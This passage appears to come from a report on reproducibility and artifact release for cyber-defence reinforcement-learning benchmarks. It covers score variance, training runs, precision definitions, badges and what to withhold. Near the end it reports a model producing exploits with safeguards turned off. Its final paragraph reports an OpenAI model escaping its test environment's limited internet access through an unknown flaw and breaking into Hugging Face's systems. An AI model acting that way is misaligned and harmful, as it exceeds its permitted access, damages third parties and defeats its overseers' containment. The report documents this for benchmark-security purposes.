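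They also reproduced H-MARL Expert. Four runs averaged −131.34, with an interval from −140.61 to −122.08, which contains the published −129.53. The environment and policy seeds changed together between runs, so this interval covers both sources of variation, whereas the KEEP interval covers only the policy's choices on one set of 100 episodes.

The "±" after a published score can mean several things. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (2024), which introduced the H-MARL defender, reports a score of −129.53 ± 44.60 for it. The "±" there is the standard deviation over 100 episodes, so the standard error is a tenth of that, 4.46. The *Trident* paper reports ±0.87 for the same defender, but this is the standard deviation of three averages, each over 500 episodes. A reader who took both figures as the same measure would think the *Trident* result was about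 50 times as precise.

Some papers give no measure of spread. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Hicks and colleagues, 2022) describes the defender that won the first CAGE challenge and reports only average scores. The defender averaged −8.09 against the B-line attacker in 100-step episodes of the official evaluation and −11.01 in a further test whose episode length is not stated. Without a measure of spread, readers cannot tell whether chance could explain the difference. The leaderboard for the second challenge gave 95 per cent intervals and the seed, but the CAGE 4 leaderboard went back to a single average per entry.

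### How much a leaderboard position means

The CAGE 4 evaluation script fixes the environment seed but not the policy seed. To measure the effect, Rice and colleagues compared their four KEEP runs episode by episode. If the scenario largely determined the outcome, each episode would score about the same in all four runs. Instead, repeated scores for the same episode had a standard deviation of 59.39 points, while the differences in difficulty between episodes accounted for a standard deviation of only 21.03. The policy's share of the variance is therefore

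59.39² / (59.39² + 21.03²) = 88.9 per cent

This share includes the effects of the policy's choices, since a different action can change what the attacker and users do next. Its 95 per cent interval is wide, from 71.6 to 99.8 per cent, because a few episodes vary greatly. Without the five most variable episodes, the share falls to 72.0 per cent.

Together, the two sources give a standard deviation of 63.0 points for a single episode. The standard error of a 100-episode average is a tenth of that, about 6.3 points. The first two entries on the CAGE 4 leaderboard scored −113.81 and −118.46, a difference of 4.65 points. If their scores vary as much as KEEP's, that difference has a standard error of √2 × 6.3, or 8.9 points. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about −13 to 22, so the second entry could easily be the better defender.

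If the true difference were 4.65 points, a test would need roughly 2,900 episodes per defender to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Nobody outside the two teams can run that test, because neither released its code or trained model. The 60-point gap between KEEP and H-MARL Expert is far too large for sampling variation to explain.

Identical defenders can also score differently. The best and worst of the four KEEP runs were 14.9 points apart. In another pairing, one run beat the other in 66 of 100 episodes, a difference that would be significant under a standard test even though both runs used copies of the same model.

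Testing both defenders on the same environment seeds removes differences in difficulty from the comparison. In CAGE 4 this helps only a little, because difficulty accounts for little of the variance. Fixing the policy seed as well lets another group repeat a score exactly, but that score is still one of many the defender could have received.

The number of episodes can also overstate how many different scenarios a test covers. KEEP's own copy of the evaluation script builds only one scenario per process when it runs episodes in parallel, so a test of 100 episodes on 12 processes contains at most 12 different scenarios. If the user also sets a seed, the script plays the same scenario 100 times. Rice and colleagues know of no published score that came from the script's parallel mode.

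### Training the defender again

All of these tests use one trained copy of each defender. The three copies of KEEP that Rice and colleagues trained from scratch scored −316.72, −218.71 and −189.97, a spread of 126.7 points, which is more than five times the width of the interval for the released model. The three scores average −241.80, and the same formula gives an interval from about −407 to −77, so three runs provide little basis for predicting the score of a fourth.

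Testing each copy for longer would hardly help. For R trained copies and E episodes per copy, the standard error is roughly

SE = √[s_T²/R + s_E²/(R × E)]

where s_T is the standard deviation between trained copies (about 66 points here) and s_E is the standard deviation between episodes (about 63). Three copies with 100 episodes each give a standard error of 38.5 points. With 1,000 episodes each, it falls only to 38.4. Training six copies and testing each on 100 episodes would reduce it to about 27.

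Unfinished training may explain some of the spread, since two of the three copies were still improving when training ended. KEEP's developers did not record how long they trained the released model, so nobody can tell whether the new copies had as much training. The training code generates 25 episodes for each update but learns from only five of them, a fault that Rice and colleagues left in place for these runs. In a separate test, they used all 25 and kept the total number of episodes the same. One copy improved from −316.72 to −254.45, while another barely changed, from −218.71 to −224.07.

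Additional training can appear to help or harm depending on the training seed. Rice and colleagues continued training the released KEEP model against a milder version of their Wrecker attacker, using three seeds. The average score rose by 69.8 points in one run and fell by 52.1 and 124.2 in the other two. A team that made only the run that improved would have concluded that more training helps.

Reporting only the best of many training runs can be equally misleading about what a method usually produces. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) trained defenders 25 times for each of several reward functions and tested each defender over 1,000 episodes. With one reward function, in a 50-machine network where the order of moves was random, the attacker controlled an average of 26.98 machines, but only 0.94 against the best of the 25 defenders.

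### How many training runs are enough

The number of runs depends on the difference that a team wants to detect. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference Δ between two training methods, each needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between training runs. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, calculates that detecting a gain of five percentage points in its own experiments takes 16 runs per method, while detecting a gain of two takes 99. It warns that using the standard deviation between test episodes in place of σ gives a meaningless answer.

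For the 60-point gap between KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the formula gives about 20 training runs per method. This assumes that both methods vary as much as the three new copies of KEEP, which is a very rough estimate. The existing results therefore show that one released model is better than the other, but not that H-MARL's training method is reliably better than KEEP's.

McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five training runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims. Even five runs can mislead when methods score similarly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2021 study of Atari games by Agarwal and colleagues, in which comparing simple averages of five runs made a meaningless change look like an improvement more than half the time. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the runs to reduce the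 influence of extreme results. The bottom quarter of a defender's runs still needs reporting separately, because it shows how badly training can go.

Three runs can give similar scores by chance, which makes the interval calculated from them too narrow. *CRAX* (2026), a set of tests for safe reinforcement learning, compared intervals from three and 20 runs on eight tasks. On two of the tasks, the 20-run interval was wider because the first three runs had happened to give similar scores.

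### A review of 66 papers

The review by McFadden and colleagues shows how often published work has such problems. They searched in April and December 2025, found 1,603 papers, and kept the 363 that had appeared at leading venues or averaged more than ten citations a year. They then screened these for topic, language and length, which left 66 papers from 2018 to 2025.

Two reviewers checked every paper for 11 methodological pitfalls and marked each as present, partly present or absent. They agreed on 81.5 per cent of their judgements and settled the rest by discussion. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.712, which is usually considered substantial agreement (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

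The papers had an average of 5.8 pitfalls, including partial cases, and every paper had at least two. The review's totals imply about three clear cases per paper.

The review found that 66.7 per cent of the papers did not adequately address variation between training runs, including 57.6 per cent that did not discuss it at all. Only 31.8 per cent fully reported their hyperparameters, which are training settings such as how strongly each update changes the policy. The most common pitfall, in 71.2 per cent of papers, was failing to show fully that training had continued until performance levelled off.

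An experiment in MiniCAGE, the faster version of CAGE 2, shows why another group needs the hyperparameters. McFadden and colleagues trained 20 defenders with the default settings and 20 with each of three variations that changed a single setting, and the final scores differed greatly. After 2.5 million steps, defenders with two of the variations were still improving, so a comparison at that point would partly measure how fast they learned.

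The percentages do not describe research on CAGE 4, because few of the papers concern network defence and the reviewers excluded systems in which several agents learn together.

Another of their experiments shows why they recommend comparing trained agents with one that acts at random. In this experiment, agents edited a record of a malicious program's behaviour until a detector classified it as harmless. Random edits worked well, so much of the trained agents' success came from the edits available to them. Defence tests should also include a defender that does nothing. In CAGE 4, this defender scored −6,592.68, far below KEEP and H-MARL, but in the Swedish range it beat most of the trained and rule-based defenders.

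### Measures to report beside the reward

A reproducible score can still be a poor measure of defence. Hicks and colleagues point out that the average reward shows only how well an agent has learned to maximise that reward. They recommend also recording how often the attacker reaches each machine, which attacks it uses and where the defender acts, all taken from the simulator's state.

The H-MARL developers compared two CAGE 4 defenders whose rewards were almost the same. One uses a single policy for all its decisions, while the other, H-MARL Meta, learns when to switch between separate policies for investigating and recovering machines.

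| Measure, averaged over 100 episodes | Single policy | H-MARL Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | −180 | −181.62 |
| Machines free of the attacker | 77% | 77% |
| Time a machine stays compromised | 56.08 steps | 62.63 steps |
| Recoveries made on infected machines | 27% | 61% |
| Times the attacker stopped the operational service | 1.54 | 1.14 |

The developers conclude that H-MARL Meta is the more effective defender. It disrupted far fewer healthy machines and lost the critical service slightly less often, but the attacker stayed longer on the machines it had compromised. The companion measures have no uncertainty intervals, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

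Bates and colleagues propose a measure that does not depend on the reward. At each step, they count the compromised machines during the step and again at its end, and keep the larger number. If the attacker takes a third machine and the defender restores it before the step ends, the usual reward reflects two compromised machines, but this measure is three.

One study compared the standard CAGE 2 reward with a sparse one, which gives a point only when the attacker holds nothing beyond its starting position. Defenders trained in MiniCAGE with the sparse reward had an average of 1.29 compromised machines, compared with 1.41 for those trained with the standard reward. The attacker also gained full control of enterprise servers 1.31 times per episode against the sparse-reward defenders, compared with 21.80 times against the others.

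Bates and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards produce better and less risky defenders, but the standard reward did better on other measures in the same test. In the worst 5 per cent of cases, the average number of compromised machines was 3.11 with the sparse reward and 2.02 with the standard one. The attacker disrupted the operational server 0.28 times per episode with the sparse reward and 0.03 times with the standard one. An organisation that depends on that server might reasonably prefer the standard reward.

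A benchmark should also measure how much harm the defender itself does. *BlueSTAR* (2026), which tests defenders on live cyber ranges, penalises them for disrupting machines where the attacker is not active. The penalty is 1.0 for isolating a machine and 0.3 for restarting it, multiplied by a weight for how close the machine is to critical equipment. Needlessly isolating an engineering computer with a weight of 0.9 is penalised nine times as heavily as isolating an ordinary workstation with a weight of 0.1.

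### Two definitions of a correct restore

Recovery precision is the share of a defender's recoveries that were correct:

precision = correct recoveries / all recoveries

The formula does not define "correct". Rice and colleagues compare two definitions. Under the ground-truth definition, a restore is correct if the attacker was on the machine in the step before the restore finished. Under the evidence definition, it is correct if an alert had named the machine since its last recovery.

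If an ordinary user sets off a false alarm on a healthy machine and the defender restores the machine 20 steps later, the restore is correct under the evidence definition but needless under the ground-truth definition. The opposite is true if the defender restores a compromised machine that has raised no alert.

For the same KEEP restores, precision is 45.6 per cent under the ground-truth definition and 71.6 per cent under the evidence definition. The ground-truth figure is well above chance, since the attacker was present on only 18.9 per cent of the machines that the defenders could restore. Ground-truth precision falls to 33.3 per cent if Remove actions are also counted, as in the H-MARL paper. The evidence definition can help show whether a defender responds sensibly to what it sees, but only the ground-truth definition measures how many healthy machines the defender disrupted.

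Precision also depends on when researchers check for the attacker. In their first analysis, Rice and colleagues checked after each restore had finished. Every successful restore had already evicted the attacker by then, so it counted as a mistake, which put KEEP's precision below 1 per cent.

Higher precision does not guarantee a better score. Rice and colleagues' supervising rule, which ordered restores only for compromised machines, raised KEEP's precision to 65.2 per cent. Even when the rule waited for agents to be free, the score was not clearly different from KEEP's. A defender that made one correct restore and then did nothing would have perfect precision, so evaluations should also report the number of restores and the number of machines left compromised.

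### Five published comparisons

Rice and colleagues examined the CAGE 4 leaderboard and the four 2026 papers they found that compare a new defender or attacker with KEEP or H-MARL. For each, they checked whether a reader could identify the exact trained model, the seeds and spread of scores, the scoring rule and scenario, and the attacker. None of the five sources gave all of this information. Two of the papers introduce new defenders, HC-MARL and ACDZero, the second of which searches through possible futures.

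| Comparison | Main problems |
|---|---|
| CAGE 4 leaderboard | No seeds, sampling mode or spread on the page, and no public model for the top four entries |
| *Trident* | Scores a retrained KEEP (−202.34) without identifying the exact trained model |
| ACDZero | Does not define a correct recovery, and gives KEEP an unexpectedly small spread |
| HC-MARL | Uses seven defending agents, while the standard scenario has five, and compares them with the weaker version of H-MARL |
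| *No One Architecture Fits All* | Does not identify the H-MARL model, and gives no seeds or spread |

HC-MARL's two versions score −131.6 and −146.2, well ahead of H-MARL Meta (−181.62) but behind the stronger H-MARL Expert (−129.53). The HC-MARL comparison lists the Meta score as H-MARL's, so it shows a lead that disappears when Expert is the baseline. The HC-MARL paper also reports about 230 restores per episode in a separate test. CAGE 4 deducts a point for each restore, so an episode with that many would lose more points from restores alone than the total loss reported in either score. Either the scores leave out this penalty or the scored runs used far fewer restores.

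ACDZero reports a recovery precision of 71 per cent for its own defender and 61 per cent for KEEP. KEEP's precision can be 33.3, 45.6 or 71.6 per cent depending on how precision is defined, so readers cannot interpret the comparison without knowing which definition ACDZero used. ACDZero also gives the standard deviation of KEEP's score as 21.07, while Rice and colleagues measured standard deviations between 49.40 and 83.33 in their four runs. They had not asked ACDZero's developers about this difference, so it may have an innocent explanation.

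To make future scores comparable, Rice and colleagues propose five disclosures. The table applies them to the first of their four KEEP runs.

| Disclosure | What to state | Example: KEEP, −187.32 |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact | Checksum and size of the trained model, code version, and whether the model is the released one or a retrained copy | Released model with its checksum, and code from 18 November 2025 |
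| Sampling and spread | Sampling or greedy mode, both kinds of seed, number of episodes, and what the spread measures | Sampling mode, environment and policy seeds 0 to 99, 100 episodes, standard deviation of 61.24 between episodes |
| Criterion and scenario | What the score counts and on which scenario, with the definition behind any precision figure | Total reward per episode in the original CAGE 4 scenario |
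| Adversary | The attacker used | Standard CAGE 4 attacker |
| Counting | Whether action counts show orders or completed actions, how many restores there were of each, and whether the score includes the charge for them | 77.46 restores ordered and 77.1 completed per episode, with the charge included |

The checklist records whether a model is a retrained copy, but it does not require more than one training run. Two teams could fill in every row and still get different scores only because one team's copy happened to train better. To support a claim that one training method is better than another, a team also needs to report the score of every copy it trained, including the lowest-scoring ones.

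## Releasing the testbed and keeping it usable

Other researchers can use a checksum to identify which trained defender earned a score. To check the score, they also have to download that defender and its testbed and get both running, possibly years later and on different computers.

### What a complete release contains

| Item | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Code at a fixed revision | Identifies the exact version of the testbed and defender behind the score |
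| Exact dependency versions | Stop a newer library from breaking the code or changing its behaviour |
| Machine images, or the recipes that build them | Give every group the same target machines |
| Scenarios, rules and attackers | Set every defender the same task |
| Seeds | Let others repeat individual episodes |
| Trained agents | Let others test the defender itself, since retraining may produce a different one |
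| Raw logs | Let others recalculate the score, or apply a corrected scoring rule to old runs |
| Licence | Gives others legal permission to copy, change and pass on the material |
| One command that regenerates a headline number | Shows a new user whether the installation works as it should |

Small omissions can stop a release from working. Rice and colleagues found that both leading public CAGE 4 defenders need version 15.0.2 of pyarrow, a data-handling library, although neither repository lists it. Without that version, the reinforcement-learning library RLlib fails to load. The repositories also omit the download location for the right build of PyTorch, a neural-network library, so the installer fetches one meant for graphics processors. The two defenders' other requirements conflict, so Rice and colleagues built a separate container for each.

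Incomplete logs can hide faults in the benchmark itself. The CAGE 4 evaluation script saves each agent's actions and observations and the total reward for each episode, but not the reward at each step or the true state of the network. KEEP's copy of the script saves nothing when run from the command line. Rice and colleagues think these gaps are why nobody had measured the harm done by discarded orders before. They had to write their own recorder to measure it.

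Releasing a trained agent also affects which baselines later researchers use. KEEP came fifth of 14 in the CAGE 4 competition, but none of the four teams above it released code or a model. KEEP became a standard baseline because other groups could run it.

Without a licence, others have no right to redistribute a testbed. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) describes a framework for rerunning published experiments with language models. Its developers did not include the original artifacts, partly because some lacked a licence. The framework downloads each artifact when a user needs it, so it can no longer rerun an experiment if the original researchers take the files down.

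### How often released code runs

In the August 2026 audit, Chen also measured how often such problems occur. Chen found 104 papers published since 2023 that use language models or software agents to reproduce, confirm or exploit vulnerabilities. Of these, 59 (56.7 per cent) had a publicly accessible artifact.

Two more artifacts were online when Chen first checked but were gone when Chen tried to download them. Both were on a service that hosts code anonymously during peer review, and their links had expired. Another anonymous link led to a copy of a different project's benchmark. A working link is therefore weak evidence that a paper's code is available.

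Chen then tried to run 18 of the 59 artifacts. Ten completed their stated workflow without any changes. Another completed its workflow after Chen repaired its software environment without changing the attack code or success checks. The other seven failed both times.

| Cause of failure | Artifacts |
|---|---|
| No list of dependencies in the main folder | 5 |
| Dependency list in a format that the installer pip cannot read | 2 |
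| Missing software, plus a need for outside services or datasets | 4 |

The causes add up to 11 but only eight artifacts failed at first, so some must have had more than one fault. The two unreadable lists were for uv, a newer installer that the CVE-Bench team adopted to make its builds more repeatable, so those failures may be partly due to the audit's own tools.

The repairs took between 7 and 132 seconds, with a median of 42, and needed at most three installation commands. These times cover only installing listed dependencies, and in most cases the artifact still failed afterwards. A quick repair cannot replace an outside service that has closed or a dataset that the developers never released.

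If the 18 artifacts are typical of the 59, roughly a third of the 104 papers have an artifact that another group could run with little effort. But the sample is small, and the 95 per cent interval for 11 of 18 is 39 to 80 per cent. Chen also excluded papers whose methods use only reinforcement learning, so the audit does not show how often trained network defenders run. An artifact could also complete the workflow without giving the published result.

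Old operating systems caused a different kind of failure in Chen's tests of individual vulnerabilities. Many of the build scripts download packages from servers that drop an operating system once its support ends. Chen repaired three of the 20 pilot cases by changing one to three lines to point the scripts to an archive of old Debian packages and correct some incompatible commands.

Recipes are smaller and easier to inspect than finished machine images, but they work only while their download sources exist. Where licences allow, a team can release the recipe and store a finished image with it.

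### What conference reviewers check

Many security conferences now ask volunteers to examine the artifacts of accepted papers, and award badges to those that pass. Olszewski and colleagues, whose 2023 study Chen cites, checked whether machine-learning papers from leading security conferences came with code and whether it built. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) summarises the study as showing that artifact evaluation improves the rate of successful reproduction. Some of the difference could arise because authors with better code are more willing to submit it for evaluation.

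The ACM defines five badges. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) and sysartifacts' *Badges*, a guide for systems conferences, explain the requirements. The last column shows how these requirements apply to a defence benchmark.

| Badge | Requirement | Example for a defence benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Available | The artifact is in a permanent public archive with a unique identifier | Anyone can download the testbed |
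| Functional | It is documented, consistent, complete and possible to run | A reviewer can start the network and run an episode |
| Reusable | It is also well structured and easy to build on | Another team can add its own defender |
| Results Reproduced | Other people obtained the main results using the authors' artifact | A reviewer reruns the released defender and gets a similar score |
| Results Replicated | Other people obtained the main results without that artifact | A second team rebuilds the benchmark from its description |

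The ACM does not specify how reviewers should test for these badges, so the amount of checking behind a badge can vary between conferences.

Under its 2026 rules, USENIX Security, a leading security conference, requires authors to share their artifacts when they submit a paper or explain why they cannot. If reviewers reject the explanation, the authors must share the material or lose their place at the conference. After a paper is conditionally accepted, a committee checks that everything the authors promised is in permanent storage. Research archives such as Zenodo qualify, but GitHub and personal websites do not. An earlier version of the rules accepted a link to a fixed revision on GitHub, which identifies the exact code but stops working if the owner deletes the repository.

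Checks that the artifact works and reproduces the results remain optional. At least two reviewers examine each submission. USENIX Security's *Submission instructions* give them about four weeks to discuss problems with the authors, who can improve the artifact during that time. Authors also write an appendix, usually no more than three pages long, that links each main claim to the steps for reproducing it.

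secartifacts' *Results*, part of a website that records these evaluations, lists 114 artifacts for NDSS 2026, another major security conference. Of these, 112 earned the Available badge, 97 Functional and 70 Reproduced. At the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, the corresponding numbers were 56, 46 and 37. The differences are not failure rates, because authors choose which badges to apply for.

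### What the badges leave unchecked

Reviewers have little time to run experiments. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy's *Artifact Evaluation Process* asks authors to propose experiments that take at most one day. Authors whose studies take longer can offer a smaller version if they explain why it still supports their claims. Reviewers then look for results within an allowed tolerance rather than an exact match.

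A day may be enough to run a released defender through 100 simulated episodes, but the Swedish evaluation's 134 two-hour episodes would take more than 11 days on a single copy of the range. Training a defender many times to measure the variation between trained copies can also take too long. According to cTuning's guide for reviewers at a computer-architecture conference, rerunning the training of a deep-learning model can take weeks or months, so some artifacts cannot earn the Reproduced badge. A team that has earned the badge for a defence score should therefore state whether the reviewers retrained the defender or only reran it.

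Reproducing a result does not show that the benchmark measures the right thing. A success check that accepts a fake attack will accept the same attack when a reviewer runs it. CVE-Bench was one of the ten artifacts that ran without changes in Chen's audit, but its developers had previously needed to correct several of its checks.

The badges also do not certify that an artifact is safe to install. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes a study by Rani and Rossow of 509 artifacts from leading security conferences, many of which contained insecure code. After removing false alarms, they judged that 41.6 per cent of the common findings could cause security problems in practical use. The review recommends that authors pin dependency versions, document what the software does on a network, and remove passwords, keys and overly permissive settings.

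The documentation for a cyber-defence testbed should list its deliberate weaknesses, so that users can tell a planted weak password from one the developers left in by mistake. USENIX Security requires authors to flag any artifact that performs malicious or destructive operations, so that reviewers can isolate it before installing it.

A badge also does not guarantee that the artifact will be easy to use later. Mirkovic, Balenson and Liang tested this in *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges* (2026), using 97 artifacts from two conferences, some recent and some from 2020. All had passed the check for reproduced results. They tried to run each artifact without contacting its authors, usually for no more than an hour. Ballon reports the results in *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse*.

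| Stage | Artifacts left |
|---|---|
| Earned the badge | 97 |
| Could be found, with no essential parts missing | 85 |
| Needed no unusual hardware or software | 62 |
| Ran within an hour | 43 |
| Ran with less than ten minutes of active work | 23 |

Three artifacts that had worked during the study stopped working within four months. The low numbers are not evidence that the original reviewers made mistakes, because those reviewers had more time, tested the artifacts when they were new, and could ask the authors for help. A group that wants to use a testbed two years later may have none of these advantages, so developers should ask someone outside the team to install it from the written instructions alone.

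### Correcting faults without losing old scores

Developers who maintain a testbed eventually find faults in it, and correcting them can make new scores incomparable with old ones. The original CAGE 2 software is still public, while Emerson and colleagues released their corrected version separately, together with the faster MiniCAGE. Because the corrections changed some actions, rewards and observations, researchers who report a CAGE 2 score have to specify which software produced it.

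One option is to freeze the benchmark. Its old scores then remain comparable with one another, but every new defender is also evaluated with the known faults still in place. The CAGE 4 maintainers leaned towards this option when they proposed documenting the Restore penalty and leaving the code unchanged.

Another option is to correct the software and rerun the old defenders. This works only if their developers released the trained models, which rules out the top four CAGE 4 entries. Even then, the comparison may be unfair to a defender trained under the faulty rules, which can lose points simply because the rules have changed. Retraining it on the corrected version removes that disadvantage but adds variation between training runs. Emerson and colleagues suggest keeping a leaderboard in the CybORG++ repository, along with the code and trained weights of the best defenders, which would make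 such reruns much easier.

A change log helps readers decide which old results they can still use. The log for CVE-Bench 2.0 by Zhu and colleagues explains each of the two main corrections, gives the number of tasks affected, and reports how far success rates fell. It also lists smaller repairs, including one for runs in which the grading program and the web application started in an unpredictable order, which could change the result, and one for a task that had problems on recent versions of Linux. A team that kept its results for each task can set aside the results for tasks that changed and compare the rest, though with some caution, because the new version also has longer time limits.

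These options work best together. Developers can keep the old version, give the corrected one a new number, run several released agents on both, and publish the differences. When the ACM swapped the meanings of two badges in 2020, it similarly left old documents unchanged and began printing the version of the definitions on each new badge.

Archives such as Zenodo provide two kinds of permanent identifier, one for a particular version and one that always leads to the latest. Researchers who publish a score should cite the first kind, because after an update the second no longer leads to the software used to produce the score. The second is useful to people who want to build on the testbed.

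Developers also need to notice when they change a benchmark by accident. One of NetForge RL's 342 automated tests replays a fixed episode and compares a digital fingerprint of the result with a stored one. If an edit that seemed harmless changes the fingerprint, the developers know that old and new scores may differ. Jankowski also provides a program that writes out the agents, observations, rewards and ending conditions in a form that other software can read. A frozen, numbered specification of the whole benchmark is still planned.

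Somebody has to do this work after the paper appears, and research projects often end before then. In *Living Artifacts*, Mirkovic and Balenson argue that badges have made artifacts better and more available but have not led more researchers to build on them. They propose "living artifacts", which other researchers can update and adapt while the published version stays in an archive. Each new version would link to the original and credit its maintainers. The proposal relies on shared public facilities, including SPHERE, which their own institute helps run. It does not guarantee that anyone will volunteer to maintain a particular testbed.

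### What to publish and what to withhold

The main argument for releasing everything is that outsiders can then find mistakes. Ding and Wu could identify CyberGym's inconsistent entries because they had access to its patches, builds and crash reports. AISI's Zero Energy range had a configuration mistake that gave attackers a better starting position, but only AISI and those it works with could have found it.

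The reasons for withholding material from a release depend on the material. Published solutions can end up in a language model's training data. Developers can train on a public test set, deliberately or not. Working attack tools can help criminals, particularly if the flaw they exploit is new and many systems are still unpatched.

Zhu and colleagues keep most of CVE-Bench's solutions private. They offer the reference exploits on request and published one as an example in July 2025. According to Steel.dev's *Coding agent benchmark*, a commercial list of benchmarks, this is to prevent contamination of training data. As a result, few people can confirm that all 40 tasks are possible. The one public solution failed when Chen ran it, perhaps because version 2.0 had changed the rules of that task, although Chen's set-up could also be responsible.

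At the start of each run, CVE-Bench's containers instead generate the secrets that agents must steal, using a seed that the user can set. The code can therefore be public without revealing the secrets, and another group can still recreate a run exactly. However, this does not protect the method of reaching the secrets.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can turn 898 known flaws into working attacks. Each task comes in a container with the vulnerable code, an input that triggers the flaw, a description and the patch. By default, the agent does not see the patch, which makes the conditions closer to those of a real attack, but researchers can still use it to check the task.

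Wang and colleagues argue that such tests help defenders judge which flaws are serious and whether protections work, although the same skills help attackers. Withholding the solution to an old, patched flaw gives less protection if a model can write its own. In their tests, with safeguards turned off and two hours per task, Claude Mythos Preview produced working attacks for 157 of the flaws. However, no model succeeded on most of the flaws within the time limit, so a ready-made attack would still save an attacker considerable work.

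Government ranges are often closed. AISI publishes descriptions of its ranges and models' results on them, but not the ranges themselves. This keeps the tasks out of training data and the attack routes out of public view, but other researchers have to rely on AISI's account. The Swedish team also could not share its emulated network or attack tool.

Simulators avoid much of the problem. NetForge RL contains no working attack code, since it models each exploit as a probability of success and uses CVE numbers only as labels. Jankowski can therefore release the attackers along with everything else. NetForge RL's held-out networks are also public, so training and testing stay separate only if developers don't train on them.

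Authors who need to withhold part of a testbed can often still release the rest. USENIX Security recommends putting sensitive files in a permanent archive with restricted access, but still requires authors to publish everything else. *Badges*, the 2026 rules of the ACM conference CAIS, lets reviewers certify that a private artifact works and reproduces its results. At least a few independent people have then run the artifact, though readers cannot repeat the check.

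Withheld answers also need protection from the agents under test. In July 2026, an OpenAI model taking the ExploitGym test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026) reports that the model had only limited internet access. It first escaped through a previously unknown flaw in the server that supplied software packages to the test environment.
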